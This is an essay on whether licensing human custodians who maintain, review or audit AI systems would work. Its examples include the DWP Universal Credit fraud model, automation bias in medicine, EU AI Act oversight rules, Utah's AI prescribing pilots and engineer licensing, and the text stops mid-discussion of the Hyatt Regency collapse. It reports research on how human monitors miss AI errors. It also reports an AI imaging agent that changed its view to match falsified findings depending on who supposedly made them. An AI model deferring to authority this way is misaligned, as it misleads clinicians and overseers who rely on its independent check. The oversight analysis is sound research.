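# Licensed Human Custodians for AI Systems: How Licensing Might Work and Who Would Check the Licensers

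## What a licensed AI custodian would do

A licensed AI custodian would maintain, supervise or audit an artificial intelligence (AI) system and would need legal permission to do so, much as a doctor needs permission to practise medicine. A public body would grant the licence after a test of competence and could revoke it for bad work. "Custodian" is not an established legal title. The proposed role combines jobs that people already do, mostly without a licence. It raises the questions of whether licensing would make people better at looking after AI systems and who would oversee the licensing body.

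### One benefit payment and the people around it

Universal Credit is Britain's main welfare payment for people of working age, and a new claimant who cannot wait for the first payment may ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's public records on algorithmic tools, reports 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25. Since May 2022 the department has used a machine learning model, trained on past cases, to score requests for fraud risk before paying them.

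The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes what happens when a model scores a request for an advance above a threshold. Payment stops until a caseworker has reviewed the evidence and approved or declined the advance. The caseworker does not see the score or know whether the model sent the case, because the department mixes in requests from a control group to guard against bias. The review delays payment to honest claimants by a median of one day, and they have the trouble of finding extra documents.

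The department's Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service owns the model. The department retrains it when its performance drops significantly or when a fairness check finds disparities. Caseworkers decide on the payments. The department entered "N/A" under "required training", perhaps only because people who never see the score don't need training to interpret it.

The Department for Work and Pensions tests its own model for fairness, and the National Audit Office, which audits public bodies independently of government, examines the department. The office reports to Parliament. In January 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee asked to see the results of a fairness analysis that the department had carried out a year earlier but had not released. The department briefed members in private that June. The Department for Work and Pensions (2026) wrote to the committee again on 10 July 2026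 about the model's effectiveness. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes the Public Law Project, a charity, which told the committee that the department "has rarely been proactive" in publishing information about its machine learning.

There is no mention in the department's record of a licence to build, review or check the model. The proposal would add a licensing body and someone to oversee it, neither of which exists in the current arrangement.

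### Three jobs, and why one person cannot do two of them

Maintaining a system means keeping it fit for use by choosing the data, setting the threshold, watching performance and retraining. Intervening means approving, changing or stopping what the system does in a particular case, which people in the field call having a human in the loop. Auditing means checking against stated criteria and reporting a conclusion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) sorts auditors by their tie to the organisation they audit: internal auditors work for it, external auditors work under contract to it, and third-party auditors are not hired by it.

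A single licence might cover all three jobs, and one person might be good at each, but the same person cannot credibly maintain a system and audit it. Auditors call it self-review when someone audits work they did or advised on. Dishonesty is one risk, but even an honest maintainer who picked the training data will tend to test for the faults they considered while picking it and miss the ones they overlooked. The maintainer would also have to deal with any bad finding.

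The fairness check on the advances model shows how this works when an institution takes the maintainer's place. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment published that July, compared how often the model referred each group's requests for review and how often caseworkers then refused payment. The department counted a refusal as a correct referral. Claimants aged 55 to 65 went to review 2.80 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but their referrals were correct only 0.58 times as often. Non-UK nationals went to review 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and their referrals were correct about as often (0.97 times). The department saw "minimal concerns of discrimination", kept the model in service and promised to retrain it.

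An outsider could have read these numbers more harshly or more kindly. Multiplying the two ratios gives the relative frequency of requests that the model referred and a caseworker then refused. For non-UK nationals the product is about 2.2, so the extra reviews roughly matched extra refusals. For the 55-to-65 group it is about 1.6, well below that group's review ratio of 2.80, and the model looks clearly worse. Someone more worried about honest claimants would point out that, as a share of all requests, reviews ending in approval were also more than twice as common among non-UK nationals. Of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, the department could measure only age, because too few claimants had answered its optional questions about the rest.

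To its credit, the department published the awkward figures, but it also chose the test and decided whether its own model had passed.

The check has another weakness, which would remain even with a separate auditor. Because a refusal counts as a correct referral, a caseworker who wrongly refuses an advance makes the model look more accurate. The National Audit Office says the department then feeds review outcomes back into the algorithm. Careless intervention would therefore undermine both the maintenance and the audit of the model, even if everyone acted in good faith.

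### Four kinds of permission

People use the word "licence" loosely for several different arrangements. Registration is entry on a public list. Anyone who opens a café in England must register it with the local council, but the cook doesn't have to pass a test first. Certification is a recognised body's statement that a person, process or product meets a standard. It is optional, so a personal trainer can take clients without it, though a gym may prefer one who is certified. Licensure is stricter. Drivers, for example, must pass a test to get a licence, can lose it, and break the law if they drive without it.

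Accreditation applies to organisations that judge others. A shopper who buys organic eggs relies on the firm that certified the farm, and another body accredits that firm as competent to certify farms.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices brokerage firms in the United States, told firms in *Qualification and Registration of Associated Persons Relating to Algorithmic Trading* (2016) that staff primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm must register as securities traders from 30 January 2017. The rule also covers those who supervise or direct such work from day to day, according to the order from the SEC, the federal securities regulator. The National Law Review explained that these people must pass an examination and keep up continuing education. FINRA calls this registration, though it works much like a licence.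 The examination covers basic obligations under securities regulation, so passing it does not prove that a person can keep an algorithm from malfunctioning.

### Who checks the checker

Licensing moves the problem of trust up a level. Caseworkers check the model, an auditor checks both, a licensing body checks the auditor, and someone then has to check the licensing body. Each checker can make mistakes, be bribed or be neglected. The same is true of any checker added above them, so the chain has no natural end.

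The advances model already provides a small example. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, looked into whether the model disadvantages people by nationality and closed the matter in August 2026 without further action. IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) lists the evidence that reassured it, much of which came from the department: classified information that the department showed IMA staff, partly on a site visit; the department's own fairness assessment and transparency record; and reports by the National Audit Office and the data protection regulator.

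The IMA was also reassured to learn that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. But other facts in a claim can vary with nationality, and the department had itself reported the ratio of 2.27, so the question remains largely open. The classified material may have contained a good answer, but outsiders cannot tell, and people who check the checkers usually have the same problem.

Auditors in other industries have been compromised by "selection, payment, or employment by auditees", according to *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of how to design third-party AI audits.

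Neglect is easier to overlook, because the checker does the work properly but little changes as a result. In the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the office's head, Gareth Davies, qualified his opinion on the department's accounts because of fraud and error in benefit spending. A qualification is an auditor's formal statement that something material is wrong, and this was the 38th year the accounts had received one. Davies also repeated an objection, first made in 2018–19, that the department blames claimants for some errors its own records should have caught. Neither finding concerns the advances model. Overpayments have fallen from 7.7% of benefit spending outside the State Pension in 2021–22 to 6.0% in 2025–26, so the pressure may have helped. But the auditor's independence did not by itself give anyone the power, or perhaps the means, to fix the problem.

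Established professions have partial answers to the question of who oversees the overseers. Cen and Alur note that auditors customarily audit one another. In finance, auditors also answer to public bodies such as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States, but those bodies need oversight too.

### How the question reached AI policy

The question of what an AI auditor must know became pressing when legislators began to require audits before there was an agreed answer. In 2021, New York City passed a law that requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias each year by an independent auditor.

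In 2022 Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues published *Who Audits the Auditors?*, which they called the first comprehensive field scan of AI auditing. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations, interviewed ten leaders in the field and collected 152 survey responses. Fifty-six of the respondents had taken part in an audit. Most of these auditors came from the United States, and only one each came from Africa, Asia and South America.

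The field surveyed was busy and had few rules. Only 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and tools. Of the 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied any documentation and four linked to results. Several of the others cited confidentiality agreements with clients. Eighty per cent had recommended changes that the system's owners never made, and 65% could get no commitment to fix the problems they found within a set time. Licensing auditors would not change those last two figures unless somebody also had a duty to act on what auditors report.

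Independent auditors were more likely to lack the access they needed. Among contractors, 58% reported lacking access to necessary data or technical parts of the system, as did 50% of auditors with no contract and none of the in-house auditors. Audit labels could also be unreliable. The hiring-software company pymetrics promoted as a "third-party audit" a study that it had funded and that several of its employees had co-written, and many researchers objected in an open letter.

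Respondents agreed almost unanimously (95%) that the law should require audits, and 82% wanted mandatory disclosure of at least some results. They were much less enthusiastic about formal accreditation of auditors, which ranked in the bottom three of 13 regulatory options, with 75 people placing it last. Costanza-Chock and colleagues still proposed to "formalize evaluation and, potentially, accreditation" of auditors in the last of their six recommendations. They wanted to guard against cursory audits, but feared that accreditation could become a rubber stamp or exclude the journalists, academics and community groups who had exposed some of the best-known harms.

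That reluctance deserves some weight, particularly since nearly two thirds of the respondents were not auditors and had no trade to protect. But it applies only to auditing, one of the custodian's three jobs, because the survey had no question about whether maintainers or caseworkers should need permission to work.

By 2026 the discussion had moved from whether to audit AI towards who is fit to do it. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* argued that the state had in effect called for a profession that still lacked independence standards, peer review and accreditation. Langenbucher (2026), writing on gatekeeper theory in financial markets, distinguished between established auditors, new entrants and publicly accredited gatekeepers. California took up a measure on a register of AI auditors, which AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025)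 summarised while it was still a bill.

### The nearest thing to a custodian's licence

A search in December 2026 found no jurisdiction that licenses maintaining, intervening and auditing as a single profession. FINRA's rule covers maintainers and their supervisors in one industry. Malta comes closer with its *Innovative Technology Services and Arrangements Act* (2018), which was written with blockchain in mind and recognises a "systems auditor" and a "technical administrator" as separate roles.

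Malta separates the administrator of a certified system from its auditor. According to *Summary of the 3 main acts related to blockchain technology*, a guide by the law firm Muscat Mizzi, the system must have a registered technical administrator in office at all times, and the auditor who reviews its software must be independent of everyone who owns, administers or operates it. Neither role matches that of a caseworker who rules on individual claims. Systems auditors need not be accountants, but they must show the Malta Digital Innovation Authority that they are competent. The Maltese firm Dr. Werner explains that the authority can suspend or revoke the authorisations it grants, which makes the arrangement closer to licensing than the word "registration" suggests.

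In October 2019 the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *AI ITA Guidelines* (2019) announced an extension of the certification scheme to AI. They included guidance for AI systems auditors and described the programme as the first national one of its kind in the world. The Authority decides who may appear on the list of systems auditors, and the business under audit hires any auditor it likes from that list on commercial terms.

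## How well people catch the errors of AI systems

Licensing custodians makes sense only if a competent person can tell when an AI system is wrong. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where reviewers already hold licences and have used diagnostic software for decades. That evidence is mainly relevant to intervention, the Universal Credit caseworker's job.

### The arithmetic of missed faults

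Suppose that a system produces 1,000 outputs a day, that 1% of them are faulty, and that a reviewer catches 60% of the faulty ones. The rest get through:

missed faults = outputs × fault rate × (1 − catch rate) = 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 4 a day

If a system makes ten errors a day and its reviewer catches 60% of them, four get through each day, or 1,000 over 250 working days. A reviewer who caught 80% would let two a day through. The original reviewer would also let two through if the system made half as many errors and the catch rate stayed at 60%. But the catch rate might fall, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. If it fell to 40%, three errors a day would get through.

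The formula leaves out false alarms and the time each review takes. In this example 990 outputs a day are sound, and a reviewer who wrongly overturned 5% of them would spoil about 50 good outputs while stopping six bad ones. One person working eight hours would have 29 seconds to review each output.

The 60% figure is an assumption. Measured catch rates depend heavily on the task, the reviewer and how often the machine has been right before.

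### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two mistakes people made with older automated systems, such as those in aviation. Some acted on bad advice, and others overlooked a problem because the system had not flagged it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest experimental estimate from Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had made the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

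| Radiologists | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the wrongly labelled images wrong. All of these people were doctors doing a task from their own specialty. However, no real AI produced the suggestions, and a product that erred 12 times in 40 would probably soon lose its users' trust. The experiment measures how far people follow a machine they have just learned to rely on, and its percentages do not apply directly to a hospital.

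Results with a working model look much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which the same pathologists read cases with and without the AI. They were considerably more accurate overall with it. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). In 32 readings, pathologists became less accurate after seeing its answer, and 12 of those met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. That is one harmful adoption for every ten errors the model made. This ratio leaves out cases that a pathologist would have got wrong anyway, so it doesn't measure how often pathologists missed the model's errors.

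In a smaller pathology experiment, experts who changed their answers to match an AI's were wrong to do so more often than they were right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked medical experts to judge whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, and then showed them an AI's estimate. Across 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. The paper puts the rate of automation bias at about 7%, which is 38 out of 560. But the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so experts must have been misled in more than 7% of the cases where it was wrong.

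*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine recruited online pieceworkers to judge matters they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks close to their real work, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent. That counts in favour of licensing, which would select people with expertise and give them something to lose.

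*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians and made no difference to those of specialists. Together with the mammogram results, this suggests that the people who gain most from an AI's advice are also the least able to reject it when it is bad. Employers will be tempted to pair the AI with cheaper, less experienced staff because it improves their performance most.

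*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whatever its label. A licensing examination that taught candidates to distrust computers would therefore address only part of the problem.

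### Rare faults and fading skill

A reviewer who has seen 500 sound outputs in a row expects the next one to be sound too. They start to see doubtful cases as fine and spend less time searching for faults. This loss of vigilance makes rare faults hard to catch, and it gets worse as the system improves.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) measured how the rarity of cancer affects its detection by breast-screening radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workflow of an urban hospital, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a session where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The radiologists had no AI assistance, so the result shows the effect of rarity alone. A reviewer of AI outputs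 would also face automation bias.

In the earlier example, a person who catches 88% of faults would miss 1.2 a day, and one who catches 70% would miss three. A test in which half the questions contain a fault would overstate how well a candidate would catch faults at work.

Skill can also fade through disuse. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. Doctors who had grown used to the tool seemed to find fewer adenomas without it.

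This observational study did not assign doctors at random to use AI, so a change in the mix of patients or in workload could explain some of the drop. The drop is still worrying because the doctors were experienced and the comparison covered only months. There is less evidence about trainees. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that students who use a chatbot just to get answers may never learn to form a diagnosis, but it relies largely on viewpoint papers and surveys.

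A custodian who only ever approves a machine's work would gradually lose the knowledge needed to reject it. A one-time exam would not detect this loss. Nuclear regulators, by comparison, require reactor operators to requalify.

### Who takes the blame

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School who studies government use of algorithms, thinks that policymakers rely on human reviewers without allowing for their weaknesses. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argued that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it anyway makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use. The agency can point to the human who signs off on each decision, the vendor can say that its product only gives advice, and neither has to show that the system works.

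Green would require an agency that wanted to use an algorithm to justify doing so first, with evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after the public had democratically reviewed and approved the justification. It would therefore have to show that caseworkers can catch errors before putting a system such as the Universal Credit advances model into service.

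The reviewer may also be blamed when the system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who are blamed for an automated system's failure even though they had little control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish, then a researcher at the Data & Society Research Institute, coined the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the person protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary from EPIC, a community of ethnographers.

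An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, cites as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner and the safety driver in an Uber test car. The Uber car was driving itself when it killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company. American crash investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that nearly always works. The driver was at fault, but so was Uber, which had given one person a task that people are known to do badly.

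A licence could make this worse. An injured person, an employer and a prosecutor would each have a named person to blame, one with a professional duty to notice the error, and revoking that person's licence would cost less than repairing the system.

Supporters of human oversight can reply that most reviewers have never worked under good conditions and would do better if they did. Training is the usual suggestion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors gain more from AI when they have had some training in it. This is modest support for training, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment had far more training than any short course could give.

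Authority to stop the system is just as important, because a reviewer who spots a fault but cannot act on it cannot prevent the harm. A licence might help provide that authority. A doctor can refuse an employer's instruction on the grounds that following it would put their licence at risk, and a custodian could do the same. The refusal would be less effective if the employer could find another custodian willing to sign off.

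The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green's complaint to the Financial Times that human overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Workload limits would address this. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make experts follow wrong advice more often, but their errors were larger when they did. More time might therefore reduce the damage from automation bias without making the bias less common. It would also give reviewers a chance to check the underlying evidence, which nobody can do properly in 29 seconds.

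Another remedy, which needs no extra training, is to hide the AI's verdict from the reviewer, as the Department for Work and Pensions does with its model's score. This works only if the reviewer can decide from the evidence alone. It would be of little use where the reviewer has to check the AI's output itself, such as a prescription or computer code.

### What European law asks of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on the subject. For "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and access to essential services, it divides responsibility between the provider that develops the system and the deployer that uses it.

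The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that its overseers can understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the law mentions by name, to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

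*Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a compliance firm's guide, summarises Article 26 of the Act as requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also give these people the support they need. The employer decides who meets that description. The Act requires no examination or licence, so there is no licence to revoke if an overseer does the job badly.

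The Act also sets no minimum catch rate. A radiologist who knows about automation bias could still follow a wrong suggestion. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that a requirement for effective human oversight is hard to check with traditional compliance testing. It is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a stop button exists than to confirm that somebody would press it in time. According to the paper, Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific requirements.

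None of these European duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III. According to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products that already have their own safety rules. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows further dates for some systems that public authorities use, the latest at the end of 2030.

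### Loosening a doctor's oversight in Utah

In Utah, licensed people are reviewing an AI system under a plan to reduce their role in stages. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. Adults in the state answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved treatment pathways. Utah ordinarily requires a licence to practise medicine but has relaxed that requirement for the pilot.

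Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a report for Becker's Hospital Review, describes three stages of physician review. The company's own account, as given in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), has the most detail:

- For the first 100 patients, two licensed physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it.
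- In a second stage of up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or an escalation to a doctor.

To move up a stage, the company must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval. Published accounts differ on some points. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly reviews in the third. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, as saying the second stage covers the next 500 or so patients, which would bring the total to about 600.

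Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a failure rate could be when no failures have been seen. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. After 100 patients without a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 500 it could be about 0.6%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients without one.

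Those limits hold only if someone notices every failure. If reviewers catch only 60% of failures, the limits on the true failure rate rise to 5% and 1%, because the original calculation covers only the failures reviewers would catch.

For the first 100 patients, two physicians can correct a bad prescription before anybody uses it, so a clean record in that stage reflects the AI and the doctors working together. It is weak evidence of how well the AI performs alone, which the second stage depends on. The agreement target is meant to measure the AI's own judgment, but it is imprecise. An AI that matched its doctors on exactly 95 of 100 patients could have a true agreement rate from about 89% to 98%. Automation bias would also raise the score, because a physician who sees the AI's choice before making one is more likely to agree with it. The company reports that clinicians agreed with over 96%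 of its recommendations in earlier real-world cases, but automation bias may have raised that figure too if those clinicians saw the recommendations first.

Sampling in the last stage lets most errors through unless they cause visible harm. If the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 1% were faulty, a 10% sample would contain one of the ten faulty prescriptions on average, and a reviewer with a 60% catch rate would find about one every two months. That may be acceptable for acne creams, because a patient whose skin gets worse can message a doctor through the app, and the worst likely outcome is far milder than a missed cancer.

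Utah has at least avoided one kind of moral crumple zone. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service. It also forbids the company to use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's outputs cause. Because the company has already accepted responsibility, the reviewing physicians are less obvious people to blame. However, Fadul advises the company and is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot.

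This kind of evidence has built up slowly in an earlier pilot, in which another company, Doctronic, uses an AI to renew existing prescriptions in Utah. About three months after launch, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request and the state had no robust evidence of benefits. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the AI generally agreed with physicians over the first five months, based on a small sample that the company's own physicians reported. The state has begun an independent review.

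In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about Doctronic, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The following month, the consumer group Public Citizen objected to pilots that start with full review and then relax it, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is true, but continuous review by a bored physician who approves almost everything may catch fewer errors than it appears to. To know which kind of review is better, the state would have to measure how many errors the physicians catch.

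### Planted test cases

Airports directly measure how well screeners catch threats. They use a technique called threat image projection, in which software in many X-ray machines occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports the object learns at once that it was a test. If the screener misses it, the software records the miss and alerts the screener. The airport gets a catch rate for each screener, and screeners see threats more often than they otherwise would.

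The second effect may be more valuable. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) found that volunteers missed a much larger share of targets when only 1% or 2% of images contained one than when half did. Several attempts to make the volunteers more willing to report a target failed, but short retraining periods with many targets and full feedback worked. The volunteers then kept up their improved standard through long stretches in which targets were rare and they got no feedback. This was a laboratory result, and airport screeners on a long shift may not respond as well.

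A custodian's employer could do something similar by adding ten faulty outputs a day to the 1,000 in the earlier example. That would roughly double the share of faults the reviewer sees. After ten working days there would be 100 planted faults, enough to estimate a catch rate of 60% to within about ten percentage points. Evans and colleagues showed that this can work in a busy hospital by planting 100 mammograms without stopping the readers' work.

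Planting faults to test reviewers has drawbacks. Somebody must remove every planted fault before it does harm, which is easy with a picture of a gun but harder with a false prescription that a pharmacy might fill. Reviewers also lose some time on fake cases. The most serious limitation is that people can only plant faults they have thought of, so a high score shows that a reviewer catches familiar errors, but every reviewer might still miss a new kind of failure.

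In Utah's first stage, including a few deliberately wrong prescriptions among those for the first 100 patients would have shown whether the two physicians were really checking, and made the 95% agreement figure much easier to interpret.

### AI tools that help the reviewer

If people are poor at catching an AI system's errors, it might help to have the system withhold advice when its confidence is low, so that reviewers see fewer bad suggestions. Researchers call this selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment that randomised clinicians between ordinary AI advice and this version. Selective prediction reduced the harm from automation bias but led to more false negatives, cases in which a clinician missed something that was there. Perhaps some clinicians took the absence of advice as a sign that nothing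 was wrong.

Another approach is to have the AI explain its reasoning so that a reviewer can spot mistakes in it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in a wrong answer.

A separate AI can also look for faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained at OpenAI to critique code written by another model. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports. They contributed mainly by rejecting its false reports, which is a more limited job than finding bugs unaided. The models are now well out of date, and current ones would probably find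 more bugs.

Older tools of this kind have a mixed record. Computer-aided detection marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Radiologists began to rely on this tool, which was supposed to check their work, and *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites evidence that wrong prompts made them miss cancers they had found without help.

AI reviewers can be too deferential as well. The same paper tested an AI agent that reads medical images by giving it false findings after it had stated its own view. How readily the agent changed its view depended on who had supposedly made the finding. An AI checker that defers to an apparent authority would be least useful when that authority is wrong.

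A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a system produces ten faults a day and a human and an AI each catch 60% of them, each alone misses four. Together they miss an average of 1.6 if their misses are unrelated, but still four if they miss exactly the same faults. An AI checker built on the same model as the system under review, or trained on similar data, is likely to share some of its blind spots.

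In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of a new model's errors than they did of its predecessor's, and a reviewer who passed a test on the old model would need to retake it on the new one.

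## How engineers and reactor operators are licensed

If reviewers must retake a test whenever a model changes, somebody has to write the test, mark it and keep anyone who fails away from the system. American authorities have long done this for two technical jobs. State boards license professional engineers, who approve designs before anyone builds them, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the operators who run reactors. The engineer's licence is the closer model for people who approve an AI system before release, and the operator's licence is closer for people who look after one in use.

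### From degree to seal

The details vary by state, but a professional engineer usually goes through five steps:

1. Earn an engineering degree, normally from an accredited four-year programme.
2. Pass the Fundamentals of Engineering (FE) examination, often around graduation.
3. Work for about four years under licensed engineers.
4. Pass the Principles and Practice of Engineering (PE) examination in one discipline, such as civil or chemical engineering.
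5. Renew the licence every few years, in most states after some continuing education.

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) writes both examinations. According to ENR's *Civil Engineer License Exam Update Focuses on Specializations*, it generally updates the content of the civil engineering examination every five to seven years, after asking practising engineers what a competent person needs to know. Engineers do not have to take another examination to renew their licences, so someone who passed at 27 can still approve designs at 60.

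Each licensed engineer has a seal, a stamp with the engineer's name and licence number. An engineer who seals a drawing takes personal responsibility for it. The engineer must also have been in "responsible charge" of the work, which means directing and supervising it as it was done. Reading and stamping someone else's finished drawings is generally not enough.

A Missouri case tested how far this rule goes. According to the court opinion published by Ott Law, an architect refused to seal plans for a company called Landmark until it paid him another $17,000. Landmark hired an engineer, Bruce Bird, who reviewed the plans, made the changes the planning commission needed and sealed every page. Nobody claimed that the final plans were substandard, but in 2003 the state board sought to discipline Bird. Judge Michael Wolff framed the question as whether an engineer could face discipline for sealing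 work done without his "immediate personal supervision".

The board's rule applies even when the plans are good, because a late reviewer sees only the final choices and may not know which alternatives the designers rejected or which calculations they skipped. A custodian who had to approve a model trained by another team would be in Bird's position. Responsible charge therefore suits maintaining an AI system. It cannot apply to auditing, because auditors would be reviewing their own work.

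### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell into a lobby holding at least 1,500 people, killing 114 and injuring at least 186. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*, Judge Smith (1988) described how the design had changed before construction.

In the original design, six steel rods ran from the atrium roof through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor one, so each walkway hung directly from the rods. Havens, the steel fabricator, found this awkward to make and proposed two sets of rods. The upper set would hold the fourth-floor walkway, and the lower set would hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one.

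Suppose each walkway puts a load P on each of its connections to the rods. In the first design, a fourth-floor connection carries P. In the second, it carries 2P because it also holds up the walkway below. Similarly, two people can hang safely from one rope if each grips the rope. If the lower one grips the upper one's ankles instead, the rope bears the same weight, but the upper person's hands bear twice as much.

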